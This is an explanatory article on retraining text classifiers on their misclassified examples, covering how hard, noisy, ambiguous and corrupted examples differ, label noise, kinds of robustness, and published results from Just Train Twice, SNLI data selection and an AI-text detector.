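# Retraining on Misclassified Texts: Robustness, Label Noise and How to Tell Hard Examples from Wrong Ones

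## What hard-example mining is, and what makes an example hard or noisy

Hard-example mining is a way of training machine-learning models that emphasizes the examples they get wrong. An engineer trains a model on labelled data, finds the examples where its prediction differs from the recorded label, and trains again with those examples repeated or given more weight. The method began in computer vision in the 1990s, and engineers now also apply it to text classifiers and language models. It is meant to improve performance on rare and difficult cases, which ordinary training tends to neglect because they contribute little to the average loss.

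Retraining on misclassified texts selects both hard examples and wrongly labeled ones, because the model's prediction can differ from the label in either case. Suppose a model is trained to sort product reviews into positive and negative, and the training data contain the review "This kettle lasted two whole weeks" with the label "negative". The trained model predicts "positive". It may not have learned this kind of case yet, since "lasted" and "whole" appear mostly in praise and spotting the complaint takes some knowledge of how long kettles last. The label could also be wrong because the annotator clicked the wrong button. A person reading the review would agree with the label, but the retraining procedure only compares the label with the prediction, so it can't tell which explanation is correct. Giving the review more weight helps the model learn such cases if the label is right, but teaches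 it a mistake if the label is wrong.

### One round of retraining

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) described probably the simplest complete version of the method and tested it on two image and two text datasets. One round works as follows.

1. Train a first model on the whole training set in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Run this model over every training example and compare its prediction with the label.
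3. Collect the mismatches. This collection is the error set.
4. Upweight the error set, that is, make its members count for more, by repeating them or by multiplying their loss.
5. Train a second model on the reweighted data.

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For a single example it is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a p of 0.05 gives 3.0. Loss is also the most common measure of difficulty. In *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, Zhou and Wu (2021) tallied published schemes for weighting training examples and found that ten used loss and four used something else. In a task with two labels, the error set is exactly the texts with a loss above 0.69. With three or more labels, some texts with a loss above 0.69 are not in the error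 set, because a p of 0.4 can still be the highest probability.

In symbols, if f is the first model, the error set E contains every pair (x, y) of text and label for which f(x) ≠ y. The second model then minimises

λ × (sum of the losses inside E) + (sum of the losses outside E),

where λ is the upweighting factor. Setting λ to 1 gives back ordinary training. In practice Liu and colleagues repeat each member of E λ times in every pass over the data. A small calculation shows how strong this lever is. Take 10,000 reviews, of which the first model gets 500 wrong, and set λ to 20. The second model now trains on 19,500 reviews per pass, and 10,000 of them are copies from the error set. Five per cent of the data has become just over half.

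The first step stops early because a large network that trains for long enough fits nearly all of its training examples, including those with wrong labels, which leaves the error set almost empty. Stopping late leaves only the examples that are hardest to fit, while stopping very early also leaves many ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the number of training steps, together with λ, by testing the second model on a small validation set.

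Some methods add new examples instead of repeating old ones. In *LLM2LLM* (2024), a stronger "teacher" language model writes examples that resemble the ones a smaller "student" model got wrong. Errors can compound if the teacher also works from examples it wrote earlier. If the student misses a tenth of its data in each round and the teacher writes one new example for every miss, the dataset grows to about 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds, and examples from later rounds can descend from machine-written ones. Early experiments found logical errors in some of the teacher's examples, and *LLM2LLM* limits compounding by showing the teacher only examples from the original data. *CCISolver* (2025), which uses a similar loop to train a detector of code comments that no longer match the code, also warns that generating new examples from a flawed one spreads the flaw.

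### Once, in rounds, or inside each batch

Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace hard-example mining to the face detectors that Sung and Poggio built in the mid-1990s. A detector that slides a window over a photograph may process 100,000 patches of background for every object, far too many to train on and nearly all of them easy. Sung and Poggio began with all the faces and a small random sample of background, trained a detector, and ran it on more images. They added every patch that it mistook for a face to the training set, then trained again. The method alternates between using a fixed model to find examples and training the model on a fixed set of examples.

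Engineers differ in how often they repeat the cycle. According to *Loss Rank Mining* (2018), they mined once for boosted decision trees and retrained on the enlarged set, but for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, they mined several times and also dropped examples that had become easy. For support vector machines, the repeated procedure has been proved to reach the same solution as training on all the data. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the single-pass version has no such guarantee. *Just Train Twice* also selects only once. *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025), a method for finding dividing cells in microscope images, repeats the selection until performance stops improving. After each round, it uses the best model so far to reset the sampling rate of every training example, raising it for those the model misclassifies and lowering it for the rest. Under such a rule,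 a mislabelled example that the model never learns to fit is selected again every round.

The third form selects hard examples during training. Neural networks update their parameters after each small batch of examples, and freezing one for a long search would slow training badly. Shrivastava and colleagues instead took two images at a time, computed the loss on all roughly 4,000 candidate regions in them, and updated the network on the 128 regions with the highest loss. A text classifier can do the same with a large batch of texts. This form has no lasting error set, because it makes a new selection from each batch based on the current loss.

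The choice of data to search for hard examples also matters. *Just Train Twice* searches the data on which its first model has just trained, so it misses examples the model has memorised. Searching a new pool avoids this problem, but someone has to label the pool before wrong predictions can be identified. Face detection researchers avoided this labelling by searching photographs without people, where every detection is a false alarm. *Perceive, Excavate and Purify* (2023) mentions a method that finds hard examples in unlabelled video by analysing a trained detector's output from frame to frame.

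Text rarely offers such shortcuts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had people write new examples that a model would get wrong in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. It verified the development and test examples but not every training example. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) covers many more rounds of such writing, and had a second group of workers relabel each new text before the model trained on it.

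A company with a model already in service can look for hard examples in the log of the model's mistakes. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the firm Fastino Labs that starts from failures that a person or another language model has flagged. The retraining set mixes corrected failures (40 to 60%), similar inputs with a different right answer (25 to 35%) and a sample of the old training data (10 to 20%). The system rejects an update that breaks more than two previously correct answers on a held-out set. Naive retraining on the failures lowered performance by up to 43 points, though this figure comes from the firm's own benchmark of synthetic logs with rising noise. The paper also notes that an error may come from the data, the limits of the model or a bad label, and that each needs a different repair.

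### Five kinds of misclassified text

Researchers use the word "hard" loosely. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared methods that score the difficulty of training examples and found that methods which seem to measure the same thing target different things, including wrong labels, outliers and rare but valid cases. Exact definitions are possible if we imagine giving a text to many competent annotators, people who know the language, the subject and the instructions, and recording the share who choose each label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) reviews work that stores labels as such distributions. Most training sets hold a single vote or a majority verdict, so the full distribution is usually unknown.

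A *hard example* has the label that competent annotators would give, but the current model gets it wrong or fits it only late in training. A *noisy example* has a wrong label or reference text, one that competent annotators would not choose or would withdraw on a second look. An *ambiguous example* is a text to which competent annotators validly give different labels. A *corrupted input* is a text damaged in typing, scanning or transcription, though its label may still be right. An example *beyond the model's capacity* is correctly labelled, like a hard example, but more training does not help because a model of that size and design cannot represent the rule that yields the answer and can at most memorise the single case.

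The invented reviews below all carry the label "negative". Suppose that the model gives that label a probability of 0.05 in each case.

| Kind | Review | Annotators out of ten who would choose "negative" | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | "This kettle lasted two whole weeks." | 10 | More training on such reviews |
| Noisy | "Boils fast, pours cleanly, would buy again." | 0 | A corrected label |
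| Ambiguous | "I have bought four of these kettles in two years." | 5 | Keeping both labels |
| Corrupted | "Lld craoked on dav one, scnt it hack." | 10 | Cleaner text, or practice on damaged text |
| Beyond capacity | "My old kettle took four minutes for a litre. This one needs ninety seconds for a quarter of that." | 10 | A larger or different model |

The loss is 3.0 in all five rows, and all five reviews enter the error set. Since the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label, it carries no trace of why that probability is low. (The last review is a complaint because ninety seconds for a quarter of a litre makes six minutes for a litre, a sum that a small classifier has no means of doing.)

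The annotators' votes separate the noisy review from the ambiguous one, and both from the other three. Vote shares alone are not always enough, since one dissenting vote in ten may be a slip or a defensible minority reading. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates variation from error by the annotators' reasons. Different labels chosen for valid reasons are variation, and a label chosen for an invalid reason is an error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives sloppiness, misread instructions and a faulty interface as examples of invalid causes.

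Ambiguity also limits how low the loss can go. If annotators split evenly between two labels over the four kettles, the best a well-calibrated model can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.69 whichever label the dataset records. Retraining can reduce the loss further only by making the model memorise one annotator's choice.

For the remaining three kinds the votes are identical, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Damage to a text is often visible. Whether a text is too hard for a model depends on the model's capacity, and a large classifier may easily handle a review that a small one can't. Zhou and Wu build this into their theory by assuming that the best model complexity for easy examples is lower than the best complexity for the data as a whole. The practical test is to train a bigger model and see whether the error goes away.

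The kinds also overlap. A scanning error that drops the word "not" can make a clear review ambiguous or make its label wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that the odds of a labelling error in the sentence pairs of *VariErr NLI* were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. They used the same annotations to infer ambiguity and to count errors, so their method may have produced part of that link.

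The remedy for a rare example also depends on whether it belongs to the task. Seedat and colleagues separate atypical examples, which are unusual but belong to the task, from outliers, which come from outside it. Either may have a high loss. A kettle review in Scots dialect is atypical, and the sensible response is to collect more like it. A recipe pasted among the reviews is an outlier and a candidate for removal.

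Scores more refined than the loss can have the same problem. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty about two photographs of harmless moles throughout training. One is mislabelled "melanoma" and the other is correctly labelled but difficult. The paper finds that uncertainty alone cannot reliably tell such cases apart.

The proportion of hard and noisy examples among a model's errors varies widely with the data and how the errors are selected. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were the kind of image a search for hard examples is meant to find, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model named anything that was there. *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of language models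 in Korean, sorts 5,808 wrong answers by cause and attributes 342 of them, about 6%, to defective questions with a wrong answer key, ambiguous options or a typing error. Part of the gap is probably because Guo selected only images that every model got wrong, while *KLEAR* counted individual wrong answers. Both figures come from test data, and neither transfers directly to a training set.

### Random and systematic label noise

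Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset, and how the errors arise matters as much as how many there are. In the literature reviewed by *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), estimates for common benchmarks are mostly 1 to 5% of labels, with some as high as 20%.

Random noise is unrelated to the content of the text, as when a tired annotator hits the wrong key on three reviews in a hundred. Systematic noise follows a pattern in the text. If a program labels every review that contains "broke" as negative, it will mislabel "never broke" and "broke all my expectations" every time. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) identifies such automatic labelling as a typical source of systematic noise.

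Seedat and colleagues formally define three kinds of label noise. Let i be the true label, j a wrong one, k the number of labels and x the text. Under uniform noise, a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the other k − 1 labels. Under class-dependent noise, i is recorded as j with probability p_ij, so "neutral" may be mislabelled "positive" more often than "negative" is. Both count as random here because, given the true label, the wording of the text doesn't affect the chance of an error. Under instance-dependent noise, which is systematic, the probability is p_ij(x) and also depends on the text.

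Most experiments inject random noise, since it takes one line of code, but human errors in text probably look different. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) cites evidence that the difficulty of annotating a text depends on its words, syntax and meaning as well as its true label, so mistakes are likely to cluster where annotation is difficult. Random noise also does less harm. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, which calls uniform noise unrealistic, mentions an image classification result in which deep networks performed well even when randomly assigned labels outnumbered the original ones by 100 to 1. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas systematic errors repeat the same mistake, so a model can learn them as a rule. The error set then misleads in a second way, because it leaves out the mislabelled "never broke"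 reviews, which fit the learned rule, and includes correctly labelled ones, which don't.

### Four senses of robustness

The usual argument for hard-example mining is that it makes a model more robust. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a general definition of robustness as a model's accuracy on data from a different distribution than its training data. The kind of robustness being measured depends on how the two distributions differ, and four differences need separate names.

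The first is accuracy on rare subgroups, which is the sense Liu and colleagues use. In MultiNLI, a large collection of English sentence pairs for natural language inference, pairs that contradict each other often have a negation word in the second sentence. This is a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. A model that relies on it fails on pairs with a negation and no contradiction. These failures barely lower average accuracy when the subgroup is rare. A model with 30% accuracy on a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data and 92% on the rest still scores nearly 91% overall. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 30%.

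Accuracy on damaged input is how often a model is right on text with misspellings, missing words or scanning errors that don't change the right answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) distinguishes this everyday damage from adversarial changes, which are designed to make the model fail and seldom occur by accident.

Those deliberate changes make up a third sense. An attacker may swap characters, substitute synonyms or append a distracting sentence, and the model should keep its answer. In another version of the test, an editor changes a word or two so that the correct answer changes, and the model should change its answer too. Wang and colleagues report that a significant portion of the alterations meant to preserve the correct label either changed it or left human raters in disagreement. An engineer who retrains on such texts with their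 old labels to make the model more robust adds noisy examples to the data.

The fourth sense is accuracy on data from a new source, as when a classifier trained on kettle reviews is applied to film reviews, text in another dialect, or reviews from next year's customers. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) classes both this shift and typing errors as natural perturbations, as opposed to attacks, while *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes all of these and several more in a single definition. Wang and colleagues consider robustness less well defined for models that write text instead of choosing a label, because there is no equally reliable way to decide whether an open-ended answer is right.

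A model that is robust in one sense may not be robust in another. Wang and colleagues note that for images, robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural shifts, and they found the connection largely unexplored for text. A rise in worst-group accuracy after retraining is therefore evidence about subgroups, while performance on typing errors or film reviews needs separate tests.

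## How retraining on errors changes robustness

Retraining on errors has its best-documented effect on rare subgroups. *Just Train Twice* is still the reference case for text, although its experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by today's standards. Liu and colleagues designed the method for data with a spurious correlation. A briefly trained model first fits the examples where the correlation gives the right answer, so its mistakes should come mostly from groups where the correlation fails. Giving the misclassified examples more weight in retraining should raise accuracy in these groups, without anyone having to label the training examples by group.

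### Gains in the worst group, losses on average

The two text datasets were MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues formed six groups by combining the three labels with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. CivilComments contains online comments labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic", and models trained on it tend to treat any mention of identities such as Muslim or female as a sign of toxicity. Combining eight such identities with the two labels gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. On both datasets, the best settings were two passes over the data for the first model and an upweighting factor λ of 6.

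| Training method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0% | 68.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) requires a group label for every training example and minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Its results give a rough idea of what is attainable when every group label is known. Just Train Twice closes about half of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments.

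Retraining also lowers average accuracy, by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.5 on CivilComments. The worst group in MultiNLI makes up about 1% of the data, so among 10,000 new sentence pairs with the same mix, the second model would get about five more pairs right in that group but 380 fewer right overall. Retraining is therefore worthwhile only if mistakes in the rare group matter far more than other mistakes, or if such pairs are much more common in use than in the training data.

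### What the error set contained

The error set picked out the worst group imprecisely on both text datasets. In MultiNLI, the worst group consists of pairs with a negation word and the label "neutral". A model that relies on negation words mistakes these pairs for contradictions. The error set included 67.1% of this group, but the group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The error set must therefore contain about 30% of all the data, since it includes 67.1% of the group but only multiplies the group's share by 2.2. With λ at 6, copies from the error set make up over 70% of the second model's training data.

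The rest of the error set still over-represented the groups on which ordinary training did poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the lower ordinary training's accuracy on a group, the more over-represented that group generally was. Contradictions with a negation word, on which ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy, appeared in the error set at a fifth of their normal rate.

In CivilComments, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. This group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the error set, which contained 96.9% of the group's comments. These figures imply that the error set was about 11% of the training data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that toxic comments make up 11.3% of the dataset. The match is probably not a coincidence, because toxic comments were about 8.5 times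 over-represented in the error set whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic ones appeared at less than a tenth of their normal rate. The first model had evidently called almost everything non-toxic, so its error set was close to a list of all toxic comments. Giving the error set six times the weight therefore had much the same effect as giving six times the weight to toxic comments, the rarer label.

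An experiment on images supports the idea that most of the benefit of retraining on errors comes from the mix of groups in the error set. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water, in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water. When Liu and colleagues replaced every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. When they instead removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, it fell by 6 points. Those pictures fit the correlation between bird and background, but removing them lowered accuracy because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the data, and the error set had also been correcting that imbalance.

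The replacement test is weaker evidence for waterbirds on land, the worst group, because the error set already contained 87.5% of them, so most of their random replacements must have come from the same few pictures. It is stronger evidence for landbirds on water, since the error set held only about 38% of them. If the result carries over to text, an engineer loses little by replacing a doubtful error with a correctly labelled example from the same group. But that requires knowing the groups, and the method is meant for data in which nobody has recorded them.

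### Fixing the selection or recomputing it

CVaR DRO, the second method in the table, also emphasises examples with a high loss, but it updates its choice throughout training. The name refers to the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. For n examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the method minimises

the maximum over q of q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ, where the weights q are non-negative, sum to 1 and are each at most 1/(αn).

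With 1,000 examples and α at 0.2, no weight can exceed 1/200, so the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the 200 examples with the highest current loss. In theory, this protects any subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the data. In practice, this weighting improved worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points on MultiNLI and 3.1 on CivilComments, far less than Just Train Twice. Learning from Failure, an earlier method that trains two models side by side and keeps adjusting the weights, gained 2.3 and 1.4 points.

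Liu and colleagues tested whether the constant updating was to blame by modifying their own method on Waterbirds to recompute the error set at regular intervals from the second model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes over the data, 86.8% with one every 30, 72.1% with one every 20 and 77.1% with one every 10. They retuned the other settings for each interval, so poor tuning is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy.

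Liu and colleagues also tracked which examples CVaR DRO selected. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selection swung between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% of the fixed error set, and at times the method upweighted as little as 20% of the group. This is probably because a group leaves the selection as soon as the model has fitted it, and the model then begins to fit it poorly again. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share declined as training went on. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open, and the experiment with update intervals covers only one small image dataset, but it gives some reason to be wary of reselecting examples after every batch when the aim is to help a rare group.

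### Simple balancing and the need for group labels

Because the error set nearly matches the set of toxic comments, the first model may not be needed. Idrissi and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with class reweighting, which samples the training data so that each label appears equally often in a batch. They tried 50 random settings for each method on each dataset and ran each setting five times.

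On CivilComments, class reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% and Just Train Twice 67.8%, compared with 61.3% for ordinary training. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs. MultiNLI's labels are already equally frequent, so class reweighting has nothing to correct there. It scored 68.0%, Just Train Twice 67.5% and ordinary training 67.6%, so the 4.7-point gain that Liu and colleagues had reported for Just Train Twice disappeared. Averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for class reweighting, 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ordinary training.

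It is unclear why the MultiNLI gain disappeared. Ordinary training scored almost the same in both teams' experiments, 67.9% in one and 67.6% in the other. One possible cause is the optimiser, the rule by which a model updates its parameters. Liu and colleagues trained their first model with plain gradient descent and their second with AdamW, which usually fits faster, while Idrissi and colleagues used AdamW throughout for text. A first model that fits faster would leave a smaller error set with a different mix of groups. Neither team tested this explanation, but if the gain does depend on the optimiser, it is fragile.

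Balancing can also fail. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced the labels by discarding examples of the more common one, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell to 51.2%, ten points below ordinary training. They suggest that this may have removed too many examples of rare groups. On MultiNLI, even balancing the groups themselves by reweighting reached only 69.6%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. They attribute this to the small number of pairs with a negation word, which means that training still strongly encourages a model to learn other features. Neither retraining on errors nor simple balancing achieved much of the improvement that was possible on MultiNLI.

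All these methods need group labels at some stage. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Idrissi and colleagues found that Just Train Twice lost an average of 19.7 points across their four datasets, more than ordinary training (15.6) or class reweighting (13.1).

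The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, 119 marked pictures were enough to preserve the result, though using half as many lowered it to 76.0%. The team must also already know which correlation to look for, which is the harder requirement. A team that has never noticed the link between negation and contradiction will not mark negation words in its validation set and cannot tell from average accuracy whether retraining helped.

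### Simulated scanning errors

A program can make as many damaged copies of a labelled text as hard example mining needs. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation and Hard Example Mining*, trained classifiers to detect metaphor, personification and parallelism in sentences from the essays of Chinese primary school pupils. In use, these classifiers receive text from a program that transcribes photographs of handwriting and makes mistakes. The labelled training sentences were clean, so Xu and colleagues simulated the mistakes. One simulator replaces characters according to how often a real scanner confuses them, another makes such replacements where they affect the classifier most, and a third, a neural network trained on about 40,000 pairs of human and machine transcripts, can garble whole phrases.

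The simulators produce far more damaged copies than anyone would want to train on, so before each pass the procedure measures the distance between the classifier's internal representations of each clean sentence and its copy. It then trains on the pairs that are furthest apart, along with all the clean sentences. A copy can be "hard" in this sense even if the classifier labels it correctly, so the selection can include copies that were not misclassified. The training objective also includes a stability loss, which penalises the classifier for giving different outputs for a sentence and its copy.

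Xu and colleagues then tested the classifiers on real scanning errors. More than 20 people copied the test sentences by hand and photographed them, and two commercial programs transcribed the photos. The results below are for BERT and the transcription program that made more mistakes. F1 combines the share of true cases that the classifier flags with the share of flagged cases that are true.

| Task | True cases in the test set | F1, clean training text only | F1, with all simulated copies | F1, with mining and stability loss |
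|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 156 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| Personification | 64 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 81.7 |
| Parallelism | 48 | 65.9 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

Xu and colleagues attribute gains of 2 points on metaphor and 3.4 on parallelism to mining. After rounding, these match the differences between the last two columns, which also include the effect of the stability loss, so they may overstate the effect of mining alone. The numbers of sentences are also small. On parallelism, the full method found 35 of the 48 true cases instead of 32 and raised one more false alarm. The direction is the same in all three tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but a handful of sentences can't establish the size of the effect.

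The procedure makes a new selection before every pass. Reselecting at short intervals was harmful on Waterbirds, and Xu and colleagues don't compare their procedure with a fixed selection. In their setting, however, all the clean sentences stay in training with correct labels regardless of what is selected, which may keep the classifier stable.

Each damaged copy inherits the label of its clean original, so nobody has to label it. This works only if the damage leaves the meaning intact, as Xu and colleagues assume. One of their own examples shows how the assumption can fail. A scanner turned a Chinese sentence that means "The tortoise meditated" into one that means "Jet black box". The original would count as personification because it treats an animal as a thinking person, but the damaged version would not. A copy like this carries a wrong label, and the procedure is likely to select it,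 because it selects copies whose representations lie far from those of their originals. How often this happens is unknown. The scanners got only 3.4% and 6.1% of the test text wrong, so most copies that imitate them should keep their meaning, but the procedure selects the least typical copies.

### Choosing examples for a fixed budget

A company that fine-tunes a closed-source language model, available only through its provider's service, usually can't change the loss or inspect the model during training. It can only choose which examples to upload, and it pays according to how much it uploads. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested hard-example mining under these conditions in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI Through Strategic Data Selection*. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or from a new source, and "NLI" means natural language inference.) They fine-tuned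 GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to MultiNLI. They then ran it on another 10,000 SNLI pairs and replaced part of the original training set with some of these pairs or with new ones written by the model.

The methods differ in which pairs they add. Misclassified sampling adds pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong. Uncertainty sampling adds pairs for which the model's probabilities are spread most evenly over the three labels, whether or not its top label is correct. For difficulty scoring, the model itself rates each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10. Every result is the average of five training runs. One author inspected 50 of the added pairs per method for wrong labels.

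| Pairs swapped in | Accuracy on six challenging test sets | Accuracy on five standard test sets | Wrong labels among inspected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.62% | 79.63% | 4% (original data) |
| Misclassified | 59.39% | 78.62% | 54% |
| Most uncertain | 61.07% | 80.28% | 24% |
| Rated most difficult | 60.46% | 79.92% | 16% |
| Long, complex pairs written by the model | 60.87% | 82.24% | 12% |

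Selecting misclassified pairs didn't help on average, which Stacey and colleagues attribute to wrong labels. This selection and the one made by uncertainty sampling had about a third of their pairs in common. Stacey and colleagues suggest that uncertainty sampling keeps many of the valuable examples while leaving out much of the noise. When a model is confident in an answer other than the recorded label, the label is often wrong, and uncertainty sampling skips these pairs.

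Other explanations remain possible, including the amount of data added. Uncertainty sampling could add up to 500 pairs per label, or 1,500 in all, but the fine-tuned model gets only about 7.5% of SNLI wrong, so the pool probably contained around 750 misclassified pairs. The averages also combine large gains and losses. After misclassified sampling, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on a test of everyday cause and effect and fell by 4.5 on one about implied meaning. The 54% figure comes from one person's reading of 50 pairs. Competent annotators often disagree on this task, so some of the supposed errors may be ambiguous examples.

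The gain from uncertainty sampling is small. It was not statistically significant over five runs, but it was when Stacey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.75% on the challenging sets without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered that score by about five points, and the best selection method recovered less than a third of the loss. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on SNLI itself from 85.0% to 92.5%, but a company that expects varied inputs might do better not to fine-tune the model.

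### An AI-text detector retrained on its false alarms

Pangram Labs, a Brooklyn company that sells a detector of machine-written text, reports the largest improvement from mining, based on its own measurements. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a problem well suited to hard-example mining. They had about 28 million human-written documents, but most were so easy to recognise that the network learned almost nothing from them. Performance stopped improving at about 40,000 randomly chosen examples per type of text, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with 100,000 per type.

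Their procedure repeats the following steps until the detector stops improving.

1. Train the detector on a random sample of human documents, together with a machine-written "mirror" of each, which a language model produces from a prompt that specifies the same topic and length.
2. Run the detector on the large pool of human documents and collect false positives, the human texts that it takes for machine-written.
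3. Sample up to 10,000 false positives from each type of text and have a language model write a mirror of each.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set and train again.

The mirrors keep the two labels in balance. If only the human texts were added, the detector could reduce its false positives by labeling more texts as human, or by learning that texts on certain topics are always human.

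Emi and Spero measured the effect of the mining on about 4 million human-written documents that they had kept out of it. The false positive rate on these documents fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On a site with a million human-written reviews, that would mean 200 reviews wrongly flagged instead of 22,900. The rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05% for encyclopedia articles and from 0.85% to 0.01% for books. The earlier experiment with random samples is a partial control, since it suggests that a larger training set alone would not have achieved this.

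The before-and-after comparison measures only false positives, so the detector may have become less likely to flag text overall and may now miss more machine-written text. A large shift of this kind is unlikely, because the finished detector finds over 97% of the texts from each of eight language models at a threshold that allows 1% false positives. There is also some evidence that the benefit extends to types of text that were not mined, but the report's table and text give different results. For email, which Emi and Spero left out of training, the table shows the false positive rate falling from 6.60% to 0.00%, while the text gives a rate of 0.8% after mining. For student writing, the table shows a fall from 0.75% to 0.04%, while the text describes no change.

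Retraining on errors probably worked better here than in the SNLI experiment largely because the labels were known by construction. Emi and Spero used only human documents from 2021 or earlier, when machine-written text was still rare, and they generated the machine-written mirrors themselves. If the detector flags a restaurant review from 2015 as machine-written, the detector is wrong. Almost every false positive is therefore a hard example rather than a mislabeled one, and adding thousands of them to the training set is unlikely to teach the detector mistakes.

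A few labels may be wrong or only partly right. Some text from before 2022 came from early language models or templates, and a page may carry the wrong date. Some mirror prompts also tell the language model to begin with sentences from the human original, so the label "machine-written" fits the document as a whole but not its opening. Such cases should be rare in the pool, but repeated mining would tend to find them.

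*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives still lower error rates, with a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate (the share of machine-written texts missed) of 0.3396%. The company again measured these itself, and they don't show how much mining contributed because they describe a finished product.

An outside test supports the low rate of false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, in which the paper counts any flag as an error. However, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark. Searching human documents for false alarms does not directly address this weakness, because machine-written texts that the detector mistakes for human never enter the error set.

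## Why selecting errors concentrates wrong labels

In the SNLI experiment, 54% of the inspected misclassified pairs had wrong labels, compared with 4% of the original data. Three premises together explain this difference.

1. A partly trained model disagrees with wrong labels more often than with right ones.
2. Selection depends only on this disagreement.
3. The second model can fit whatever the procedure upweights.

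All three hold often enough to make the problem common, but each has exceptions, and these help show when retraining on errors is safe.

### A worked example

A dataset of 10,000 texts might contain 9,700 ordinary texts and 100 rare cases, all correctly labelled, and 200 texts with wrong labels. Suppose the first model misclassifies 5% of the ordinary texts, half of the rare ones and 90% of the mislabelled ones. A mislabelled text counts as misclassified when the prediction differs from its recorded label, which usually means the model predicted the correct label. The error set then contains 485 ordinary texts, 50 rare ones and 180 mislabelled ones, or 715 in all. Wrong labels make up about 25% of the error set, compared with 2% of the full dataset.

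If the second model counts each selected text five times, it trains on 12,860 texts per pass, and 920 of them, about 7.2%, have a wrong label. The rare texts also gain, from 1% to 2.3%, so the same step brings both the benefit and the harm. The general formula is

new share = η(1 + (λ − 1)r) / (1 + (λ − 1)e),

where η is the noise rate (the share of all texts with a wrong label), λ is the weight of a selected text, r is the share of mislabelled texts that the procedure selects, and e is the error set's share of the data. The numerator counts the mislabelled texts and their extra copies, and the denominator counts all texts and all extra copies.

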